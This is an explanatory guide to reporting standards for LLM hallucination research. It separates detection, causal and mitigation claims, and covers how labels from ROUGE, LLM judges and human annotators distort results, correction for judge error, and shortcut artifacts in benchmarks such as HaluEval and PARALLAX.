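# Standards for reporting hallucination detection and mitigation results

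## What are detection, causal and mitigation claims about hallucination?

Large language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns learned in training and stored in their parameters. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true. A model hallucinates when its output presents as fact a claim that is false or that the source supplied with the question does not support.

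Some researchers build detectors, which score a model's outputs to identify hallucinations. Others look inside the model for what causes hallucinations, and others try to make them rarer. Evidence for one of these kinds of claim is not evidence for the others, but papers and product announcements often treat it as if it were. For example, a paper's abstract may describe a classifier that separates true answers from false ones, while its conclusion presents the same classifier as an explanation of hallucination or a way to reduce it.

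### What counts as a hallucination

An answer can be false, unsupported by its source, or both. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as output that is inconsistent with its source, even if it is correct, and a factuality hallucination as a false claim, whatever the source contains. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example that meets only the first definition. In a passage, Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when a user asks where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to specify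 the facts it checks answers against and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources.

The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" do not settle what counts as a hallucination, because papers define "extrinsic" differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) follows the usual division, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds material that the source cannot verify, though it may be true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) judges extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose training data stops in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, even when the question is asked after the 2024 Paris Games. *HalluLens* classes that answer as a failure of factuality. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is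 a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses "extrinsic" for output that is wrong about the real world, so the Tokyo answer would be an extrinsic hallucination.

Yona and colleagues propose a narrower definition that counts only confident errors, because a hedge warns the reader to check. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also argues for this definition, and its audit of papers from five major venues found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. An outright refusal is not a hallucination under either definition, because it asserts nothing. The definitions differ on hedged wrong answers, such as one that opens with "I am not sure, but maybe". Under the narrower definition, a developer can lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to hedge, even if it gives no more correct answers than before.

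Some writers prefer the term "confabulation", which has at least three meanings. The US standards agency NIST, in its 2024 profile *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, uses it for confidently presented false content in general, and also for output that diverges from the input. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, restrict it to arbitrary wrong answers, meaning those that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues mean nearly the opposite, a wrong answer that persists through every rephrasing of the question and every change of instruction or decoding setting they try. A detector "for confabulations" could therefore target either the wrong answers that vary or the ones that persist.

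### The main families of method

The detectors that need the least compute use output probabilities. A model assigns a probability to each token it produces, and a low average probability across the answer suggests a higher risk of error.

A second family of methods measures agreement between repeated samples. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy method asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers G12D. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because the answers all fall into one group, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their aim.

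Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text, so they require access to the inside of the model. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, sorts detectors by the access they need: text alone, text with probabilities, or internal states as well. A user of a closed commercial model may have only the text.

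The remaining families change what the user receives. Steering adds a vector to the activations during generation to push the output towards the truth. Because it brings in no outside data, *HACK* (2025) treats its effect as dependent on whether the model's parameters already hold the right answer. Retrieval fetches documents, and the model composes its answer from them. Training alters the parameters, for instance by filtering the data or penalising false outputs. Abstention means declining to answer, usually when a detector's score passes a threshold.

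### Scoring a detector on 100 answers

In a hypothetical test of a probe, researchers ask an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) 100 factual questions. Human checkers find 80 of the answers correct and 20 hallucinated, so the base rate, the share of outputs that are hallucinated, is 20%. The probe gives each answer a score, and a higher score means the answer is more suspect.

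Most detection papers lead with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Twenty hallucinated and 80 correct answers make 1,600 pairs. If the hallucinated answer has the higher score in 1,360 of them, AUROC is 0.85. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0. The invented probe is good by current standards. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

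An AUROC flags nothing by itself. To use the probe, its authors must choose an operating point, the threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. Suppose they choose a fairly strict one, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Correct | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 10 of 16, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the probe flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Both depend on the threshold. A looser threshold might flag 14 hallucinated and 14 correct answers, which raises recall to 70% and lowers precision to 50% while AUROC stays at 0.85. Precision also depends on the base rate and would fall if hallucinations were rarer.

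### Detection claims

A detection claim holds that a score separates hallucinated outputs from correct ones. To support it, researchers need at a minimum labelled outputs from the model in question that were not used to fit the detector. The labels need care because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, an answer that fails to match the reference string may be a valid answer missing from the list. Researchers should also compare the detector with a simpler method, since a probe that performs worse than the model's own output probabilities is hard to justify on accuracy.

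In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested probes on 500 trivia questions with seven models of between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.671, compared with 0.752 for a confidence score computed from the token probabilities. The confidence score also did better on the four next largest models. The probe can give an earlier warning, because its score is available before the model has produced any of the answer, but at that point the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.630.

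A paper on the invented probe could report that its score ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one 85% of the time, on held-out answers from one named model to one named set of questions, with 20% of the answers hallucinated. It could also give the counts in the table. It could not say that a flagged answer has an 85% chance of being wrong, because at the probe's threshold 62.5% of flagged answers are wrong. There is no evidence yet about other models or other kinds of question.

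A detection result does not show that the probe has located what makes the model hallucinate, though readers often take it that way. A probe can succeed on any internal pattern that accompanies errors, such as the rarity of the name in the question, whether or not the pattern contributes to them. Even a perfect score does not show that it contributes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a linear readout that recovers whether a statement is true with a score of 1.000, and concludes only that the information is recoverable, not that the model uses it.

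### Causal claims

A causal claim holds that changing some internal feature of a model changes whether it hallucinates, so testing the claim requires researchers to change the feature and measure how often the model hallucinates. At minimum, they need to compare results on the same questions with and without the change, then repeat the comparison with an equally large change to an arbitrarily chosen part of the model. This control is necessary because a large enough disturbance anywhere in a network will alter its output. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical language models, found that the neurons most useful for detecting hallucination were not consistently better targets for intervention than randomly chosen neurons.

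Suppose the hypothetical researchers now steer the model by adding a vector along the probe's direction at one layer. They try several strengths and both signs, and each time the model gives 20 hallucinated answers out of 100. To interpret this result, they need a positive control, which is an intervention that should have an effect and does. They add a vector that made the model refuse questions in earlier experiments, using the same layer and strengths, and the model refuses more often.

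With that control, they could say that adding this vector, at this layer and these strengths, did not change the number of hallucinated answers, although the same procedure could change the model's behaviour in another respect. They could not say that the direction plays no part in hallucination, because it might matter at other layers or in combination with features that a linear probe misses. If the refusal vector had also done nothing, the experiment would have supported no conclusion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports such a case. Its check of the steering procedure changed the answer in none of 400 items, so the paper declared the steering result uninterpretable under a rule fixed beforehand.

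The study by Roy and colleagues is the closest real counterpart. They steered seven models along the probe's direction at six strengths, and no hallucinated answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations. They say their experiments cannot determine whether the direction merely accompanies hallucination or their intervention (one layer, one position) was badly calibrated. This is the right conclusion, but in their summary they make the stronger claim that the signal "is not a causal control point" under this type of intervention. Steering too weak to change any answer would also produce a rate of exactly zero. Their models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about frontier systems anyway.

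A direction that is good for detection can be poor for control, and vice versa. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a direction separating invented entities from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 barely steered the model's behaviour, while the direction that did steer it, which was associated with refusal, was a weak detector.

A positive causal result is easily overstated as a remedy for hallucination. For example, a vector that made the model refuse every question would reduce the hallucination count to zero, so the causal claim would be sound, but the model would be useless.

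### Mitigation claims

A mitigation claim holds that an intervention lowers hallucination without an equal loss of useful answers. It does not depend on a causal claim. A score that merely correlates with error can still be used to choose which answers to withhold, so the hypothetical probe may still be useful for mitigation even though steering failed.

The minimum experiment runs the system with and without the intervention on the same questions and reports the number of correct, hallucinated and withheld answers in each condition. In the invented example, the system withholds the 16 flagged answers, so users receive 84, of which 74 are correct and 10 hallucinated. Withholding 16 answers at random would have removed about three hallucinations and thirteen correct answers, so the probe picks out hallucinations better than chance. These results would support the claim that, on these questions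 and at this threshold, abstention cut hallucinated answers from 20 to 10 and correct answers from 80 to 74.

A single percentage would give the mitigation claim weaker support. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% measures. In the example, hallucinations fell by 50% per question put to the system, but per answer delivered they fell from 20% to 11.9%, or by about 40%. Both figures are correct, and neither shows that six correct answers were lost. At the looser threshold, the system would lose 14 correct answers to remove 14 hallucinated ones, and the mitigation claim would no longer hold. An operator for whom a wrong answer does far more damage than a missing one might still prefer that setting, but anyone claiming mitigation would then have to argue from that difference in harm.

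Filtering out some of the model's 100 answers also doesn't make the model hallucinate less in the sense most readers would understand, because it still generates the same answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* correctly argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. But as Bang and colleagues observe, abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding factual knowledge. It can also remove many valid answers. Yona and colleagues estimate from a simulation that, even with an AUROC of 0.85, reducing a 25% error rate to 5% means discarding about 28% of the valid answers.

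Readers tend to take a mitigation result as the stronger claim that the method is ready for use. A deployable mitigation works under the conditions of its intended use, with acceptable drawbacks, and the invented study's 100 benchmark questions cannot establish that. Showing it would also require running the probe on real users' questions, at the base rate found there, and accounting for the extra computation and for what users do when the system declines to answer.

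## Who decides what counts as a hallucination, and how accurate are the labels?

In the hypothetical test of a probe, human checkers read all 100 answers. Real studies often have thousands of outputs to label, so researchers usually automate the work by comparing each answer with a reference answer or asking a second language model, the LLM judge, for a verdict. Errors in these labels affect every detection score and hallucination rate calculated from them. If a labelling method tends to mark long answers as hallucinated, a detector that responds to length will score well even if it doesn't identify false statements.

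### Matching answers to a reference

The strictest automatic method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it matches a string on the reference list, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It suits questions with one short answer, such as a year, but it rejects any correct answer whose wording is not on the list.

Word-overlap scores are more lenient. The most common in this field is ROUGE-L, which was originally used to grade summaries. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The score is the harmonic mean of the fractions of the two texts that this series makes up, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Detection papers often call an answer hallucinated if it scores below 0.3.

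*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how this goes wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies with a 12-word sentence that includes the right year, 1813. The reference is just "1813", so the two texts share only one word. The score is 2/13, about 0.15, and the answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any answer of six words or more scores below 0.3, however accurate it is. In another example, a model says a television season has 23 episodes instead of 24. Half the words match the reference, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct. Exact match would catch that error, but it would also reject the correct sentence about *Pride and Prejudice*.

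*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* reported in 2022 that traditional metrics correlate poorly with human judgments of hallucination. Many question-answering researchers kept using ROUGE anyway because they assumed it would be adequate for short answers.

### Rescoring detectors with better labels

Janiak and colleagues tested that assumption on 200 answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, gave to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. Three people labelled each answer, and the researchers compared their consensus with ROUGE and with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports only the ratios in the table below. The counts are reconstructed by assuming that people labelled 70 of the 200 answers as hallucinated, which reproduces all of the ratios.

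| Labelling method | Flagged | Flagged and hallucinated | Precision | Recall | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91 | 67 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The last column matches Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ROUGE has high recall because it flags almost everything, including 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge wrongly flags 24 of them. Neither error rate can be assumed to hold for other data, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The gap between the methods also appears without this selection. Across all of NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt, ROUGE rated 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct and the judge rated 39.0% correct.

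Janiak and colleagues then rescored six detectors using the judge's labels instead of the ROUGE labels, on answers from Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to three sets of questions. They report drops of "up to 45.9%" in their abstract. That figure is for perplexity, a confidence measure computed from token probabilities, whose AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Unusually, the 45.9% is the drop divided by the lower score; divided by the original score, it is 31.5%. More informatively, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

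It was also the worst of 36 comparisons, so it doesn't show that every published detection score is inflated by nearly half. On Llama, perplexity's average AUROC over the three sets rose slightly, from 0.715 to 0.725. Semantic entropy was steadier than most of the other detectors, falling from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral and rising from 0.751 to 0.760 on Llama. Most of the larger gaps narrowed when the prompt included five worked examples, which made the answers more like the references. The choice of labels can also change which detector scores highest. For Mistral on NQ-Open, eRank, which measures how widely a model's internal states spread, scored highest of the six detectors with ROUGE labels, at 0.925, while semantic entropy scored highest with the judge's labels, at 0.729.

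The rescored values are also inexact because GPT-4o-mini makes labelling mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to a detector's score pull its AUROC towards 0.5, so 0.584 may be somewhat too low.

### The length confound

ROUGE penalises long answers, so any detector that tracks length will appear to find hallucinations. Janiak and colleagues tested answer length as a detector. With ROUGE labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.934 for Mistral on NQ-Open, better than any of the six published methods. With the judge's labels, its AUROC fell to 0.634. Some of the more elaborate methods may also get much of their measured performance from tracking length. Scores from Eigenscore, which analyses the internal states behind several sampled answers, correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

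The researchers also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers and scored detection again with ROUGE labels. AUROC rose on all three datasets, although the repetition added no new content. On NQ-Open, it rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition, 0.955 after two and 0.964 after four. It rose from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The researchers don't name the detector in the table or in their discussion of it, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

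Length's success as a detector is only partly an artefact of ROUGE. With the judge's labels and worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for Eigenscore. On Llama it scored 0.721, behind both. Wrong answers tend to be longer, and in one test with Mistral they averaged more than twice the length of correct ones. A detector that exploits this may be useful, but there is no basis for claiming that it uses a subtler signal unless it beats length on the same labels. A text-similarity baseline is a related check on the dataset itself.

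The paper is inconsistent about whether length causes hallucination. When the researchers asked Mistral for detailed answers instead of brief ones, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%. They call length a contributing causal factor in the main text but say in the appendix that it is not a direct cause. The appendix's interpretation is safer, because asking for detail also changes what the model includes. In mitigation studies, an intervention that only shortens answers may appear to reduce hallucination.

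### How well do automatic judges agree?

The natural response to ROUGE's failures is to use a judge that accounts for meaning. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined five such metrics: two prompted OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and three smaller open-weight models trained to check claims. Each metric measures faithfulness, meaning whether a document supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true. They tested the metrics on 11 human-labeled datasets and split one of these into four, giving 14 sets of results.

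The metrics were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims flagged. The two best scored almost the same, 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, but they often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either metric were flagged by both. On one set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and flagged 53% of the unsupported ones, while the rates for Bespoke-MiniCheck were nearly the reverse. A researcher who read the flagged claims to learn how a system fails could reach a different conclusion depending on the metric.

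These differences also affect measured hallucination rates. On a set of dialogue summaries, all five metrics had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, yet GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims, by as much as 12.9 percentage points for one system, while two of the smaller metrics overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's largest error was 29.8 points for whole summaries. Errors are larger at this level because a summary counts as supported only if every claim in it is. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences would flag about 40% of fully supported ten-sentence responses.

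Comparisons between systems were somewhat more reliable. On the eight datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%, either by reporting a significant difference where human labels showed none or by missing one that they did show. No metric reversed a significant difference. But Godbole and Jia also found that all five metrics relied heavily on wording shared with the source. In summaries and long answers, the metrics caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the source, and they tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it. This bias could make a system that paraphrases more seem to hallucinate more.

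*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of metrics, from word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge. Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak. On two sets of dialogue responses, two metrics shared more than 80% of their correct labels, but only because both had labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were. Agreement between automatic metrics is therefore poor evidence that either one is accurate.

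GPT-4 matched human labels best on average, with a weighted F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.74, where random labels would score between 0.50 and 0.56. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, averaged 0.67. It beat GPT-4 on two of the three dialogue sets from the Begin benchmark but scored only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two sets from the HaluEval benchmark, so accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

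The study by Kulkarni and colleagues is often cited for its 37 language models, which range from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. It used them to test how the metrics respond to model size, training and sampling method. The comparison with human labels used responses included in Begin and HaluEval, so it doesn't show how accurate the metrics are on the 37 models' outputs.

All these judges are old, and newer ones are probably more accurate, but researchers still need to check their accuracy on the data in question. Comparing them with a second model is not enough. Janiak and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 agreed closely on three question sets, with kappas of 0.85 to 0.94. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, kappa was 0.71, and they dropped that dataset. High agreement between two models from one developer could also reflect shared mistakes.

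### Human labels

Every other method is judged against human annotation, which also contains errors. The three annotators in the NQ-Open study were unpaid friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Their kappa of 0.799 is high for this kind of work, but they still disagreed on some answers. A majority vote settles these disagreements but doesn't show which annotator was right. Godbole and Jia warn that the human labels in their own datasets may contain errors or ambiguous cases, and that annotators sometimes worked from different information than the automatic metrics used.

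Human annotators can't settle the definition either, as the Sherlock Holmes example showed, so their instructions are part of the result, just as a judge's prompt is.

### Correcting a hallucination rate for judge error

If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the overall hallucination rate, though not the individual labels. They need the judge's sensitivity (its recall on hallucinated outputs) and its specificity, the share of correct outputs that it passes. The flagged outputs are a mixture of real hallucinations and false alarms:

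observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of outputs as hallucinated. The true hallucination rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 / 0.85, which is about 5.9%. In 1,000 outputs, 59 would be hallucinated and the judge would catch 53 of them. It would also flag 47 of the 941 correct outputs, so nearly half of its flags would be false alarms even though it labels about 95% of outputs correctly.

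*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the observed rate and the judge's error rates. The paper estimates accuracy, so its "sensitivity" refers to correct answers. Estimating a hallucination rate instead requires swapping sensitivity and specificity. In the example, not swapping them would give an estimated hallucination rate of 0%.

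The interval can be very wide. If the 10% comes from 1,000 outputs, and people have checked the judge on 100 hallucinated and 100 correct outputs, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from the judge's five mistakes on 100 correct outputs. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the human labels would call for checking about six correct outputs for each hallucinated one, which would narrow the interval slightly, to between 1% and 10%.

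Leaving the judge out would have been better in this case, because human labels for 200 randomly chosen outputs would give an interval of about 3% to 9%. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of model answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction is most useful when a judge is very accurate or when one set of human labels can serve many evaluations.

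Reusing labels that way is risky because it assumes that the judge errs equally often on every system. Godbole and Jia estimated one metric's error rates on a single system's outputs, then used them to correct the metric's estimates of how often five other systems made unsupported claims. The correction made the estimates worse on three of four datasets. On one set of news summaries, the average error rose from 3.9 to 15.3 percentage points. The estimates were worst when the calibration system was the one with the fewest unsupported claims, because there were too few to estimate reliably how often the metric caught them. Choosing the metric's threshold so that its rate of unsupported claims matched the human rate on the calibration system reduced the average error on all four datasets.

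*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that shared calibration can reverse a comparison. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. The denominator of the correction formula (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was therefore only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen, and a small denominator magnifies any error in the numerator. On mathematics questions, the denominators were larger and did not differ significantly between the models, but shared calibration still produced a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

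Fiedler therefore recommends calibrating the judge separately for each model in a comparison, and the same reasoning applies to one model before and after an intervention. In the paper's checklist, Fiedler asks authors to report whether a rate is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether models shared those labels, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. Authors should also publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. If these are poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

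### Abstentions

Labelling methods often count refusals as hallucinations, although the usual definitions exclude them. ROUGE does so automatically, because a refusal shares few words with the reference. Janiak and colleagues had their judge label refusals separately and then counted them as hallucinations. Their figures for Llama on the 3,610 NQ-Open questions show how much this matters (percentages rounded):

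| Prompt | Correct | Refused | Wrong answer | Counted as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 43% | 4% | 53% | 57% |
| Five worked examples | 29% | 19% | 52% | 71% |

Under the paper's rule, adding worked examples raised the hallucination rate by 14 points, although the share of questions with a wrong answer hardly changed. The model refused more often and answered fewer questions correctly, which is a real loss but a different problem from hallucination. Counting refusals as hallucinations also distorts detection scores, since refusals tend to have stock wording and a detector may score well by recognising it.

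Some metrics treat abstention in opposite ways. Kulkarni and colleagues looked into contradictory results for Google's Gemma models and found that the models often declined to answer. A metric based on similarity to the source gave this behaviour low scores, while Critic and GPT-4 gave it high ones.

### What to report about labels

Authors should first define hallucination, including what they checked the outputs against (a reference list, a supplied document or the open web) and how they treated hedged answers. They should also name the unit they labelled, because a rate of 5% per sentence and a rate of 40% per response can describe the same outputs. If they label claims or sentences but report results per response, they should give the rule for combining the labels.

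If an LLM judges the answers, the report should include its exact version and full prompt. Godbole and Jia name their judge as gpt-4-0125-preview, which is more useful than "GPT-4" because developers update models under the same name. Printing the prompt lets readers catch mistakes. For example, the judge prompt in the appendix to *The Illusion of Progress* opens with an instruction to answer the question as briefly as possible, which looks like a leftover from the prompt for the model under test.

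Researchers have to measure the judge's agreement with human labels on the same questions and on outputs from the same models, using a random sample large enough to estimate the rates of both false positives and false negatives. Citing a paper in which the judge did well on other questions isn't enough. Sensitivity and specificity, with the underlying counts, are more useful than a single agreement figure because readers can use them to correct the reported hallucination rate. If people supplied the labels, the report should say how many labelled each output, what instructions they had, how often they disagreed and how the researchers resolved disagreements.

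Researchers should count correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and unscorable outputs separately. Unscorable outputs include empty or truncated responses and cases where the judge returned no usable verdict. Dropping them without comment changes the denominator of the hallucination rate, and can change which system appears to hallucinate less if one system produces more of them than another.

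## How should benchmarks be chosen and described?

Even with accurate labels, a dataset can be a poor test of a detector. Suppose its builders take the correct answers from a human-written key and have a language model generate the false ones. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the key has "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A rule that flags every answer of more than three words would separate true from false without using any knowledge of geography. A probe trained on this dataset could learn the same rule, and its high score would not carry over to a chatbot whose true and false answers are similar in length and phrasing.

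Researchers can check a benchmark for shortcuts by running an artifact baseline, a deliberately shallow method based on features such as text similarity or answer length. This shows how much of a score is due to how the dataset was built.

### Hallucinations written to order

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls a hallucination organic if a model produced it while answering normally. Many datasets contain errors that someone inserted by hand or told a model to make. For the question-answering part of HaluEval, a widely used 2023 benchmark, the builders instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to write incorrect answers. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, the paper's own dataset, contain organic errors that human annotators found in answers based on supplied documents.

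The table gives AUROC on each dataset for two detectors. One is a version of Mistral-7B-Instruct that the researchers fine-tuned on examples from the same dataset. The other is an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no extra training.

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Fine-tuned detector | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | A model told to answer wrongly | 0.999 | 0.815 |
| RAGTruth | Normal answers from six models | 0.871 | 0.825 |
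| TRIVIA+ | Normal answers from three models | 0.777 | 0.766 |

The fine-tuned detector beat the judge by 0.18 on HaluEval, but by only 0.05 on RAGTruth and 0.01 on TRIVIA+. HaluEval's errors are not simply more obvious, because the judge did no better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. The fine-tuned detector most likely learned how GPT-3.5 Turbo writes when told to be wrong, a skill that is of little use for checking normal output.

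### The PARALLAX comparison

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that shortcuts of this kind explain much of the field's reported progress. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 open-weight models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They report that in four of the datasets, the prompt contains the text of both a correct and a hallucinated answer. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the model responds freely and its responses are labeled afterwards. Their artifact baseline measures the similarity of answer texts without using the model's internals.

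The table shows AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for this baseline and for two supervised probes, which are trained on labelled answers. SAPLMA (2023) reads the activations at the last token in one layer. DRIFT, the researchers' own method, uses the differences between four of the upper layers.

| Dataset | Items | Answers in prompt | Text baseline | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 500 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
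| MedHallu | 500 | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,634 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal | 499 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| RAGTruth | 500 | No | Not given | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench | 500 | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On HaluEval, the text baseline beat DRIFT. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the researchers retested it on answers the model wrote itself. On HaluBench, both probes averaged 0.879 across the 12 models, while SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between repeated samples, averaged 0.557. A simpler version of DRIFT that joins the layers' activations without taking differences averaged 0.883, so the differences seem to add nothing. On RAGTruth, the researchers report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and they call the dataset an unsolved benchmark for activation-based detectors.

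The full comparison used only Llama-3.3-70B. The other 11 models were tested with a few methods on TruthfulQA and HaluBench, so the RAGTruth result comes from one model.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also go too far in saying that any method that only matches the text baseline is not detecting hallucination, because two methods can reach the same score using different information. Detectors also don't always use an available shortcut, as SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval shows. The repeated test with newly written answers is better evidence because it removes the shortcut and measures the performance that remains.

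### Problems with the text baseline

The formula for the baseline can't produce the published scores. It gives the score of a response *r* as

s(*r*) = cos(tfidf(*r*_hal), tfidf(*r*_ref))

where *r*_hal is the hallucinated answer, *r*_ref is the reference answer, and tfidf turns a text into a list of weighted word counts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which of the two answers is under test, so both answers in a pair receive the same score. Across a dataset of such pairs, the hallucinated answers and the correct answers have identical sets of scores, and AUROC is exactly 0.5.

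The researchers must have calculated something else to get 0.98. They may have compared each response with the reference, but then a correct answer copied from the reference would always score 1. That would be checking answers against the key, which should also give near-perfect results on TruthfulQA, where the published figure is 0.69. Chen and colleagues provide independent evidence that HaluEval leaks its labels, so that conclusion is sound, but the exact baseline values are hard to interpret.

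HaluBench may also have a shortcut. A diagram in the paper puts the text baseline at about 0.50 on the two datasets whose prompts don't contain answers, but the results table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. That is higher than the baseline's scores on MedHallu and TruthfulQA, which the researchers count as contaminated. Another of their methods, which they say needs the answer text in the prompt, scored 0.97 on HaluBench. The probes' score of 0.91 is therefore better read as 0.14 above the text baseline than as 0.41 above chance.

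They also apply their own rule unevenly. They flag a result as a possible artifact if it is within 0.05 of the text baseline, but they don't flag DRIFT's result on TruthfulQA, where its lead is only 0.04.

### Is RAGTruth really unsolved?

The full results for RAGTruth include two scores outside the range of 0.43 to 0.57. PRISM, which adds a prompt about truthfulness before reading the activations, scored 0.39. A method based on how much activations vary between samples scored 0.78. Unless the 0.78 is a mistake that needs correcting in the table, it shows that activation-based detectors can work on RAGTruth.

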